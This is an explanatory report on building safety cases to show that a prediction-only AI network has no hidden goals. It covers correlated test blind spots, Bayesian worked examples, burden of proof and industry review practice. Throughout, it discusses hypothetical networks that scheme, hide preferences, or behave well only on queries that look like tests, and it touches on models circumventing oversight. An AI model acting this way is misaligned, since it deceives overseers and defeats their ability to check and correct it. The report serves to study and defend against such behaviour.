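Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things people can't check. The exact posterior would solve this problem by definition, because its reports are its beliefs. But an imperfect network might represent a fault probability of 1/3 internally and report 0.24.

LawZero offers a partial solution. Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that labels a statement true, false or unknown, depending on how close its probability is to 1 or 0. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor might still answer "unknown" when it has the information to decide, but it wouldn't give a confident answer that is wrong. A guardrail can tolerate the missing answers by treating "unknown" as unsafe.

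Most questions about harm have uncertain answers, so Bengio turns them into questions about the posterior itself. After an alarm, for example, it is uncertain whether the machine has a fault, but "the posterior probability of a fault is between 0.3 and 0.4" is a mathematical statement that is true on the toy problem. An operator could skip the repair only if the network returned a confident answer that the probability was below 0.25. If it returned "unknown", the operator would order the repair.

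The guarantee doesn't cover every query. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network approaches the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive, and from this they prove that confident errors become rare. They acknowledge that a network with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries, which could include every query about type K. A network that consistently used too low a fault prior for type K could also confidently give the wrong interval.

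Bengio and colleagues rely on the safety theorem for cases where an inner optimizer distorts the answers that matter for safety. Such an optimizer would need to produce coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. Their answer to the problem of latent knowledge therefore depends on the same two factors that nobody can yet measure.

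## How can weak and partial evidence be combined?

Every kind of evidence described so far would miss some goals, and LawZero's theorem depends on factors that nobody has measured. A convincing case that an inference network has no goals would therefore have to combine several kinds. Engineers in other fields do this by writing an assurance argument, also called a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

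### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance argument begins with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. It also records doubts that could undermine a step, which engineers call defeaters. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the most common notation is goal structuring notation. This is a flow chart where rectangles contain claims and parallelograms explain how a claim divides into smaller ones. The "goals" in its name are claims to establish, not the goals of a network.

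In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. They sort arguments that a system is safe into four groups: it couldn't cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent it from causing one, it wouldn't cause one even though it could, and credible AI advisors vouch for it. The claim that a system has no goals belongs to the third group. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds templates and a classification of claims, arguments and evidence.

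Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims. They write the risk as a product:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

Evidence that a system has no goals lowers the middle factor. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind such evidence was too immature to be the main basis of a safety case, so they used it only to support arguments about the other two factors.

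For an inference network, the top claim might be: "On the queries it will receive in use, no preference about outcomes shapes this Predictor's answers enough to change a decision." Such a preference would have to arise in training, exist in the weights and affect the answers, so the sub-claims can cover those three stages in order.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training was unlikely to produce a preference | Training objective and safety theorem | Nobody has measured the theorem's two factors |
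| No preference formed during training | Checkpoints and other records | It may have formed gradually |
| A known inference method produces the answers | Interpretability | The unexplained remainder may contain a distortion |
| Nothing inside scores answers by their effects | Search for planning | A preference may work without a search |
| Answers are right where anyone can check them | Comparison with exact inference | The network may use another method on larger problems |
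| Related answers agree | Consistency tests | One altered assumption can keep them all coherent |
| Answers don't depend on what they will cause | Paired tests | Nobody may have varied the outcome that matters |
| These methods would find a preference | Planted goals | Accidental goals may be harder to find |

The last sub-claim isn't directly about this network. It determines how much the other null results are worth.

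Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases that attach evidence to a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it. In this example, exact answers on small problems support the top claim only if the network uses the same method on large ones, which is a separate sub-claim. If the claim that the answers are exact and the claim that the method is the same each had a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 20 percent.

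They also object to arguing that a system is safe merely because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. LawZero's proposal fits this view fairly well, since it relies heavily on how developers train the Predictor.

Some kinds of evidence can make up for each other's failures. A search for planning might find a goal that a paired test misses, so a goal stays hidden only if both methods miss it. Combining them helps less if they tend to miss the same goals.

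### Passing three tests

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a network has a goal. Investigators run three tests, each of which misses 10 percent of goals and never flags a network without one. The network passes all three.

If the misses are independent, a network with a goal passes all three tests with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A network without a goal always passes, so by Bayes' rule

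P(goal | three passes) = (0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.00011

or about 0.011 percent.

Now suppose that 5 percent of possible goals evade all three tests. Each test still misses 10 percent of goals overall, so its miss rate m on the other 95 percent must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10

which gives m ≈ 0.053. If the tests miss those other goals independently, a network with a goal passes all three with probability

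0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

Using 0.0501 instead of 0.001 in Bayes' rule raises the probability that the network has a goal 50-fold, to about 0.55 percent, even though each test is as good as before.

| Tests passed | Probability of a goal if misses are independent | Probability if 5% of goals evade every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.554% |
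| 4 | 0.0011% | 0.553% |

A fourth test with the same blind spot hardly helps, and no number of such tests could bring the probability that the network has goals below 0.552 percent. A much worse test with a different blind spot would help more. If it missed half of all goals, including half of those the other three tests miss, a pass would lower the probability to 0.28 percent.

Investigators can't tell from the miss rates of individual tests whether the tests share a blind spot. They would have to run all the tests on the same planted goals and count how many goals evade every test. If they planted 60 goals and none evaded all three tests, the share that evades all three could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, as in the last column. To show directly that the share is at most 0.1 percent, as independence implies, they would need about 3,000 planted goals, none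 of which evaded all three tests. Even then, the tests might share a blind spot for accidental goals that no planted goal revealed.

Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent changes the result. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 5 percent blind spot exists, the probability that the network has a goal after passing three tests is 0.066 percent, six times the figure for independent tests.

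### Which kinds of evidence fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In what they call an exploratory analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven methods under seven conditions that might make them fail. By their assessment, the methods that are easiest to implement share almost all their weaknesses, while the Scientist AI has relatively few. But they don't count deceptive behavior as a threat to the Scientist AI, because deception arguably requires agency. That judgment can't count as evidence that the Predictor has no goals, because it assumes that conclusion.

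Evidence about goals can be compared in the same way. Nobody has measured the entries in this table, but they follow from how each method works.

| How a goal could stay hidden | Comparison with exact answers | Paired tests in real use | Search for planning | Training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network behaves well only on queries that look like tests | Misses it | Can find it | Might find it | Might find it |
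| The goal works through many small habits | Can find it | Can find it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| It concerns an outcome nobody thought to vary | Can find it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Might find it |
| It affects only type K, one machine in 100,000 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Behavioral tests outside normal use are likely to fail together, because a network that recognized them could give exact answers, keep related answers consistent and ignore the repair rule only while being tested. Passing all three kinds of test would then be only slightly stronger evidence than passing one. Checking a random sample of answers from real use makes this shared failure less likely. For AI agents, *AI Safety* similarly proposes a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel and never queries the agent.

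Evidence from inside the network is only partly independent of evidence from behavioral tests. Investigators usually record activations while the network answers test queries, so a preference that is inactive during the tests may not show up in the activations either.

A clean training record combined with clean behavioral tests is better evidence than two sets of clean behavioral tests, because the record and the tests are less likely to miss the same preference. A preference that formed gradually might leave no visible mark on the record but could still distort the finished network's answers. If the finished network conceals a preference, it might still show up in a checkpoint saved before the network learned to recognize tests, since later training can't alter a saved checkpoint.

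All four methods miss the goal about type K because they rely on the same sample of queries, which probably contains no type K machine. Adding another method that relies on that sample wouldn't help.

Theoretical arguments can also share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues say their arguments for the Predictor's accuracy and for its safety hold independently, but both assume that it approximates the posterior over properly contextualized statements. If contextualization failed and the Predictor learned people's aims from their writing, both arguments would be weaker.

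### A second success can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled a software safety argument with two "legs", tests that the software had passed and a formal proof that it met its specification. The tests relied on an oracle, a procedure for judging whether each output was right. If the specification was wrong, the oracle was more likely to be wrong too, so both legs could fail for the same reason.

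In one plausible example, adding a proof to testing reduced the doubt to a third of what testing alone left. In others, adding a successful proof left less confidence than testing alone.

This can happen when a success is also evidence of a shared problem. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the test problems leaked into a network's training data, in which case it passes every test. Without a leak, all honest networks pass the first test, and so do a tenth of those with goals. The second test requires near-perfect answers. Without a leak, only 20 percent of honest networks and 2 percent of networks with goals pass it. Out of 10,000 networks:

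| | Networks | Pass first test | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no leak | 8,100 | 8,100 | 1,620 |
| Honest, leak | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Goal, no leak | 900 | 90 | 2 |
| Goal, leak | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Of the networks that pass the first test, 2.1 percent have goals, but the share rises to 3.9 percent among those that pass both. This is because near-perfect answers suggest a leak, in which case passing the first test is no evidence that a network lacks goals. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals happen in practice. Still, investigators who get an unusually good result should ask what else could explain it.

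### How far can testing go?

Critical computers on civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that no existing method could show that complex software meets such a requirement, even by combining different kinds of evidence.

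Testing has diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the rest take longer to find. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini say that better statistical models would not remove this limit, because the tests contain too little information.

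The same problem arises for an inference network. Suppose an operator has no idea how often the network distorts its answers, and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n answers without a distortion, the probability that the next m also contain none is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean answers, there is still about a 50 percent chance of at least one distortion in the next 10,000, and a 99 percent chance of at least one in the next million.

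Evidence from before testing can improve these figures. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats such evidence as a reason to believe that software may have no faults, and combines that belief with a record of failure-free operation. Suppose that theory, training records and interpretability make the operator 90 percent confident that the network never distorts an answer. To update this figure after testing, the operator must assume something about how often a network with a preference would distort its answers, which nobody knows.

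Conservative Bayesian inference avoids guessing by using only beliefs that experts can defend, an approach that goes back to work such as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to the risk of catastrophic failure in robots.

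Let r be the rate at which a network with a preference distorts its answers. After n clean answers, the probability of at least one distortion in the next m is

0.1 × [(1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)ⁿ]

and the method uses whichever r makes this largest. The table gives the results after 10,000 clean answers.

| Further answers | Chance of a distortion, starting with no idea of the rate | Highest chance, starting 90% confident there is none | Worst rate r |
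|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 2.6% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 9.5% | 1 in 210,000 |

At the worst rate, the distortion is rare enough that the tests could easily have missed it, but common enough to appear later. The risk that it appears in a million further answers could be almost the full 10 percent that the operator started with. Nearly all the assurance then comes from the earlier evidence rather than the 10,000 clean answers. The operator must also make sure that the 90 percent doesn't already reflect the same tests, or the operator would be counting them twice.

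If a test reveals a distortion, the developers might retrain the network and start counting clean answers from zero. It is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

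### Are the numbers worth having?

Nobody measured the 10 percent prior or the 5 percent blind spot, so a result like 0.55 percent can look much more precise than it is. Balesni and colleagues expected any numerical estimates of the risk from scheming to be badly calibrated.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses five verbal grades instead of such estimates. The review examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers decided against point estimates because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged that the results moderately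 supported the claim that the model did poorly on these kinds of test, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

Verbal grades still depend on assumptions, however. Anyone who calls three passes "strong" evidence has assumed something about shared blind spots, perhaps without noticing. A calculation makes the assumption explicit and shows how much it affects the result. Lowering the prior from 10 percent to 1 percent would make both results for three passes about a tenth as large, but the shared blind spot would still make a fiftyfold difference.

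Other assumptions matter much less, such as the assumption that the tests never raise a false alarm. If each test wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean networks, independently of the others, the probability of a goal after three independent passes would rise only from 0.011 to 0.015 percent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand a "felicitous falsehood". Assuming no false alarms would qualify here, unlike assuming that the tests fail independently.

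### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write an assurance argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that approve a conclusion without examining it. Barrett and colleagues add that AI tools can now produce coherent documents that nobody understands. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain, challenge and revise the argument, but they haven't yet tried these tests.

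Recording doubts in the argument helps only if somebody deals with them. DeepMind's safety case named several, but the reviewers complained that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. When there are many doubts, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests prioritizing them by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. In the three-test example, a shared blind spot would be near the top of the list.

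Outsiders may also find doubts that the writers of a safety case missed. Six reviewers of DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was unsafe. The case assumed that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers pointed to a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. They also found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. But the reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in what it published.

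A reviewer of LawZero's argument could look for a decision in which one false report would be enough to cause serious harm, since the safety theorem doesn't cover such cases.

Clymer and colleagues propose reviewing a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took a narrower approach and wrote three short counter-cases against the steps its argument depended on most.

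To build a counter-case about an inference network, a reviewer could start with a specific goal, such as preventing repairs to type K machines, and ask which results would have been different if the network had that goal. If all the results would have been the same, they don't make that goal any less likely.

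## Who should bear the burden of proof, and how much is enough?

A developer and a reviewer can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use the network. The developer points out that nobody has found a goal, the reviewer replies that nobody has ruled one out, and both may be right. They disagree about the burden of proof: who has to produce the evidence, what happens if nobody does, and how strong the evidence must be.

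The two questions can be answered separately. One rule might require the developer to run every test but allow it to deploy the network unless a test finds evidence of goals. Another might leave the testing to outside auditors but keep the network switched off until they are satisfied that it has none.

### Putting the burden on the developer

The usual argument for making the developer show that there is no goal has four premises:

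1. A preference hidden in a powerful Predictor could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody knows how likely this is.
3. When a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it.
4. The developer has the weights, the data and the training record, and outsiders usually don't.

The third premise is a version of the precautionary principle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to advanced AI in general, citing research on dangerous pathogens and geoengineering as precedents. They use it to argue for building the Scientist AI instead of agents. But the principle also applies to the Scientist AI if a hidden goal in that system could do as much damage.

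*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument into a regulatory proposal. Developers would have to use evidence about a model's behavior, internals and training to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. One suggested test starts with perhaps 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they seem to be monitored. The developer would have to identify these using only inputs on which all the models behave identically. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety.

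The first three premises are reasons not to use the network without evidence. The fourth is a reason for the developer to produce that evidence, even if the risk is small. None of the four determines how strong the evidence must be.

One objection is that refusing to use a network can also be dangerous. If the network was meant as a guardrail for an AI agent, an operator who rejects it and runs the agent anyway may make things worse. The precautionary reply is that the operator could leave the agent switched off, but an operator with competitors may not do that.

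The evidence may also come too late. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) acknowledges that developers may not be able to produce watertight safety cases for very advanced models before training them. It still recommends that technical teams present a safety case to the project's board before crossing each of a series of thresholds. For an inference network, this could mean auditing a small version before training a larger one, although a goal might appear only at the larger size.

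### Putting the burden on the critic

The opposite view is that whoever alleges a goal must show some sign of it. No finite set of tests can show that a large network lacks every goal on every possible input, so requiring this would block every such network. A critic can also always raise suspicion by proposing a goal about a type of machine too rare for the tests to include. Counting possible goals doesn't provide a sign either, because it doesn't show how often training produces them.

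This is a good argument against demanding proof of the strongest claim. But a developer could defend one of the more limited claims described earlier, which evidence can make probable without proving a universal negative.

Approving a network unless someone finds a sign of a goal rewards developers for not looking. A developer who runs no tests will find nothing, and a critic without access to the weights can't search them. Even with testing, if the tools detect a goal in only 10 percent of the networks that have one, this rule would approve the other 90 percent.

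A more reasonable version would give critics access and not require them to demonstrate a goal. They would only have to present a counter-case like the one in the previous section, which the developer would then have to answer. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes a similar step in OpenAI's guidelines for its own training runs. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer.

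### Letting the burden follow the training method

A third position is that a network trained only to predict fixed data should face a lighter burden than one trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), explains that reinforcement learning produces goal-seeking systems because it trains them to compute the effects of their actions and choose actions that achieve certain goals. Training on fixed data does not reward a network for the effects of its predictions. If goals are therefore less likely before testing, a developer needs less evidence from tests to reach the same final probability that the network has none.

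The same post contains a serious objection. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and Bengio says the patterns they reproduce carry those goals with them, even though this stage of training is also prediction from fixed data. Contextualization is supposed to keep the Predictor from picking up goals this way, if it works at scale, but a developer could still bring back the incentive by selecting versions of the network for their effects in use.

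Supporters can reply that the lighter burden should depend on the whole training process, and that the developer must let outsiders verify it. *AI Safety* gives the example of a company saying its product is safe, which is evidence that the company said so, not proof of safety. A developer's statement that it never rewarded a network for consequences should likewise count only as evidence that the developer said so. With these conditions, the position is sensible. The training method affects how probable a goal is before testing, but the developer, not the critic, still has to produce the evidence.

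### When is the probability low enough?

Suppose that using an inference network would save an operator $10,000 compared with the next best option. If the network had a goal, trusting it would cost $10 million on average. Call the cost of wrongly refusing B and the cost of wrongly trusting L. If p is the probability of a goal, trusting has an expected cost of pL and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Trusting is therefore better when

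p < B / (B + L)

In this example L is 1,000 times B, so p must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

The network that passed three tests in the previous section has a 0.011 percent probability of having a goal if the tests fail independently, and 0.55 percent if all three tests would miss the same 5 percent of goals. The expected cost of trusting it is about $1,100 in the first case and $55,000 in the second. The test results are the same in both cases, but the operator should use the network only in the first.

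| Evidence | Probability of a goal | Trust the network if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10% | 9B |
| Three tests with the shared blind spot | 0.55% | 180B |
| Three tests with a 10% chance of that blind spot | 0.066% | 1,500B |
| Three independent tests | 0.011% | 9,000B |

If L is between 180 and 9,000 times B, the decision depends on how likely the operator thinks it is that the tests share the blind spot. When L is 1,000 times B, the operator should refuse if that probability is above about 16 percent.

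The training method could matter just as much. If it justified starting from a 1 percent probability of a goal instead of 10 percent, three passes would leave a probability of about 0.05 percent even with the shared blind spot, and the operator could use the network. But the lower starting probability would need its own evidence.

The person who decides may not bear the whole loss. If the operator would pay only $100,000 of the $10 million and others the rest, the operator's threshold rises to about 9 percent, and one passed test is enough to get below it. This is a reason for someone other than the operator or developer to set the limit, as Wasil and colleagues propose.

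Their example of an acceptable limit for widespread loss of human control is 1 in 100,000. That limit applies to the probability of catastrophe, which is the probability that the network has a goal multiplied by the probability that the goal leads to catastrophe. With a 0.011 percent probability of a goal, the network would meet the limit if no more than 9 percent of possible goals, weighted by likelihood, led to catastrophe. With a 0.55 percent probability, that share would have to be below 0.2 percent.

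If L includes human extinction, the threshold may be so close to zero that no realistic evidence could meet it. But the formula assumes that refusing to use the Predictor is safe. If the operator would otherwise use an agent with a 1 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, a Predictor with a 0.55 percent chance of doing so would be the better of the two, though using neither might be better still.

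Each of these numbers is hard to defend. Wasil and colleagues present their limits only as illustrations, and *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined. The formula is most useful for finding which assumptions would change the decision.

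### Using the network only for advice

An operator can also make a network acceptable by giving it less to do. Suppose the network stops ordering repairs and only advises an engineer, who catches nine out of ten harmful reports. L falls from 1,000B to 100B, which raises the threshold to about 1 percent, so the network with a 0.55 percent probability of having a goal becomes acceptable.

But advice may be worth less than automatic decisions. If the benefit also falls by half, L is 200 times the new benefit and the threshold is just under 0.5 percent, so the network fails again. Restricting the network's use helps only if it reduces the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefit.

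The restriction also has to last. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that people will turn tools into agents and remove humans from the process once those humans stop contributing. An engineer who has seen a thousand correct reports may stop checking them, and L would then rise towards its original value without anyone deciding to change it. Approval to use the network for advice should therefore lapse if the engineer stops checking or the operator gives the network more control.

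### Where companies and regulators put the burden

In established high-risk industries, the burden of proof is usually on the company that wants to sell or operate something. The table compares three such industries with two approaches to AI.

| | Who produces the evidence? | What happens without it? | How strong must it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor design | The developer | No approval | Core damage expected less than once in 10,000 years |
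| New drug | The manufacturer | No sale | Trials indicate that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Critical aircraft computers | The manufacturer | No certification | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The training team | The training run should not continue | No numerical standard |
| If-then commitments | The developer | Depends on the commitment | Tests for specified capabilities |

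Drug approval is a useful comparison because it doesn't require proof that a drug never causes harm. Monitoring continues after approval because trials can miss rare side effects, just as an audit can miss a distortion that affects only type K machines. But researchers in a drug trial can observe patients' health directly, whereas auditors looking for goals have to infer a preference from its effects or from the network's internals.

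Aviation had decades to learn from accidents. In *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (The Straits Times, 2026), Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation urges AI developers to build institutions like aviation's without waiting for a catastrophe.

Some AI developers have begun to accept the burden of proof voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes them harder to produce than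 in aviation or nuclear power. Each of the senior leaders who review the documentation can reportedly veto the run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. A Predictor trained on fixed data would therefore fall outside them. In practice, this matches the third position, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

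By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it relies heavily on isolating the models. In terms of the formula, OpenAI is reducing L because it can't show that p is low enough.

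Governments can require such evidence only if they can check it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating safety, but adds that states must build the capacity to evaluate their claims. Courts could also require evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi describes a motion by Florida's attorney general to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. The attorney general must first give the court reasons to act, but an order would then prevent OpenAI from proceeding without outside approval.

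### Capabilities, incidents and goals

Most of these requirements concern what a system can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the view that safety cases may at first rely on showing that a system lacks a capability.

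This approach doesn't suit the Predictor, which is supposed to be highly capable without having goals. A test for dangerous capabilities could give the same result whether or not the Predictor had goals.

Other requirements concern behavior. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles risks covered by the EU AI Act and California law, applies to some models used only internally because they might circumvent oversight. The September guidelines include measuring alignment and tracking whether models recognize tests. thezvi complains that the guidelines don't count prevented attempts at misbehavior as incidents. A prevented attempt can be as informative about a model's goals as a successful one.

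The closest any of these arrangements comes to asking about goals is a voluntary assessment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
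- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first three would apply to an inference network with few changes. Assessors could ask whether training rewarded the effects of answers, whether paired tests show that the network responds to those effects, and whether it responds the same way in real use. The fourth would have to rely on the network's activations, because a network that outputs only a number doesn't write out its reasoning.

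Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi considers the work valuable but says the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The developer still controls much of what outsiders can see, so a critic who has to show signs of a goal may depend on the developer for the access needed to find them.
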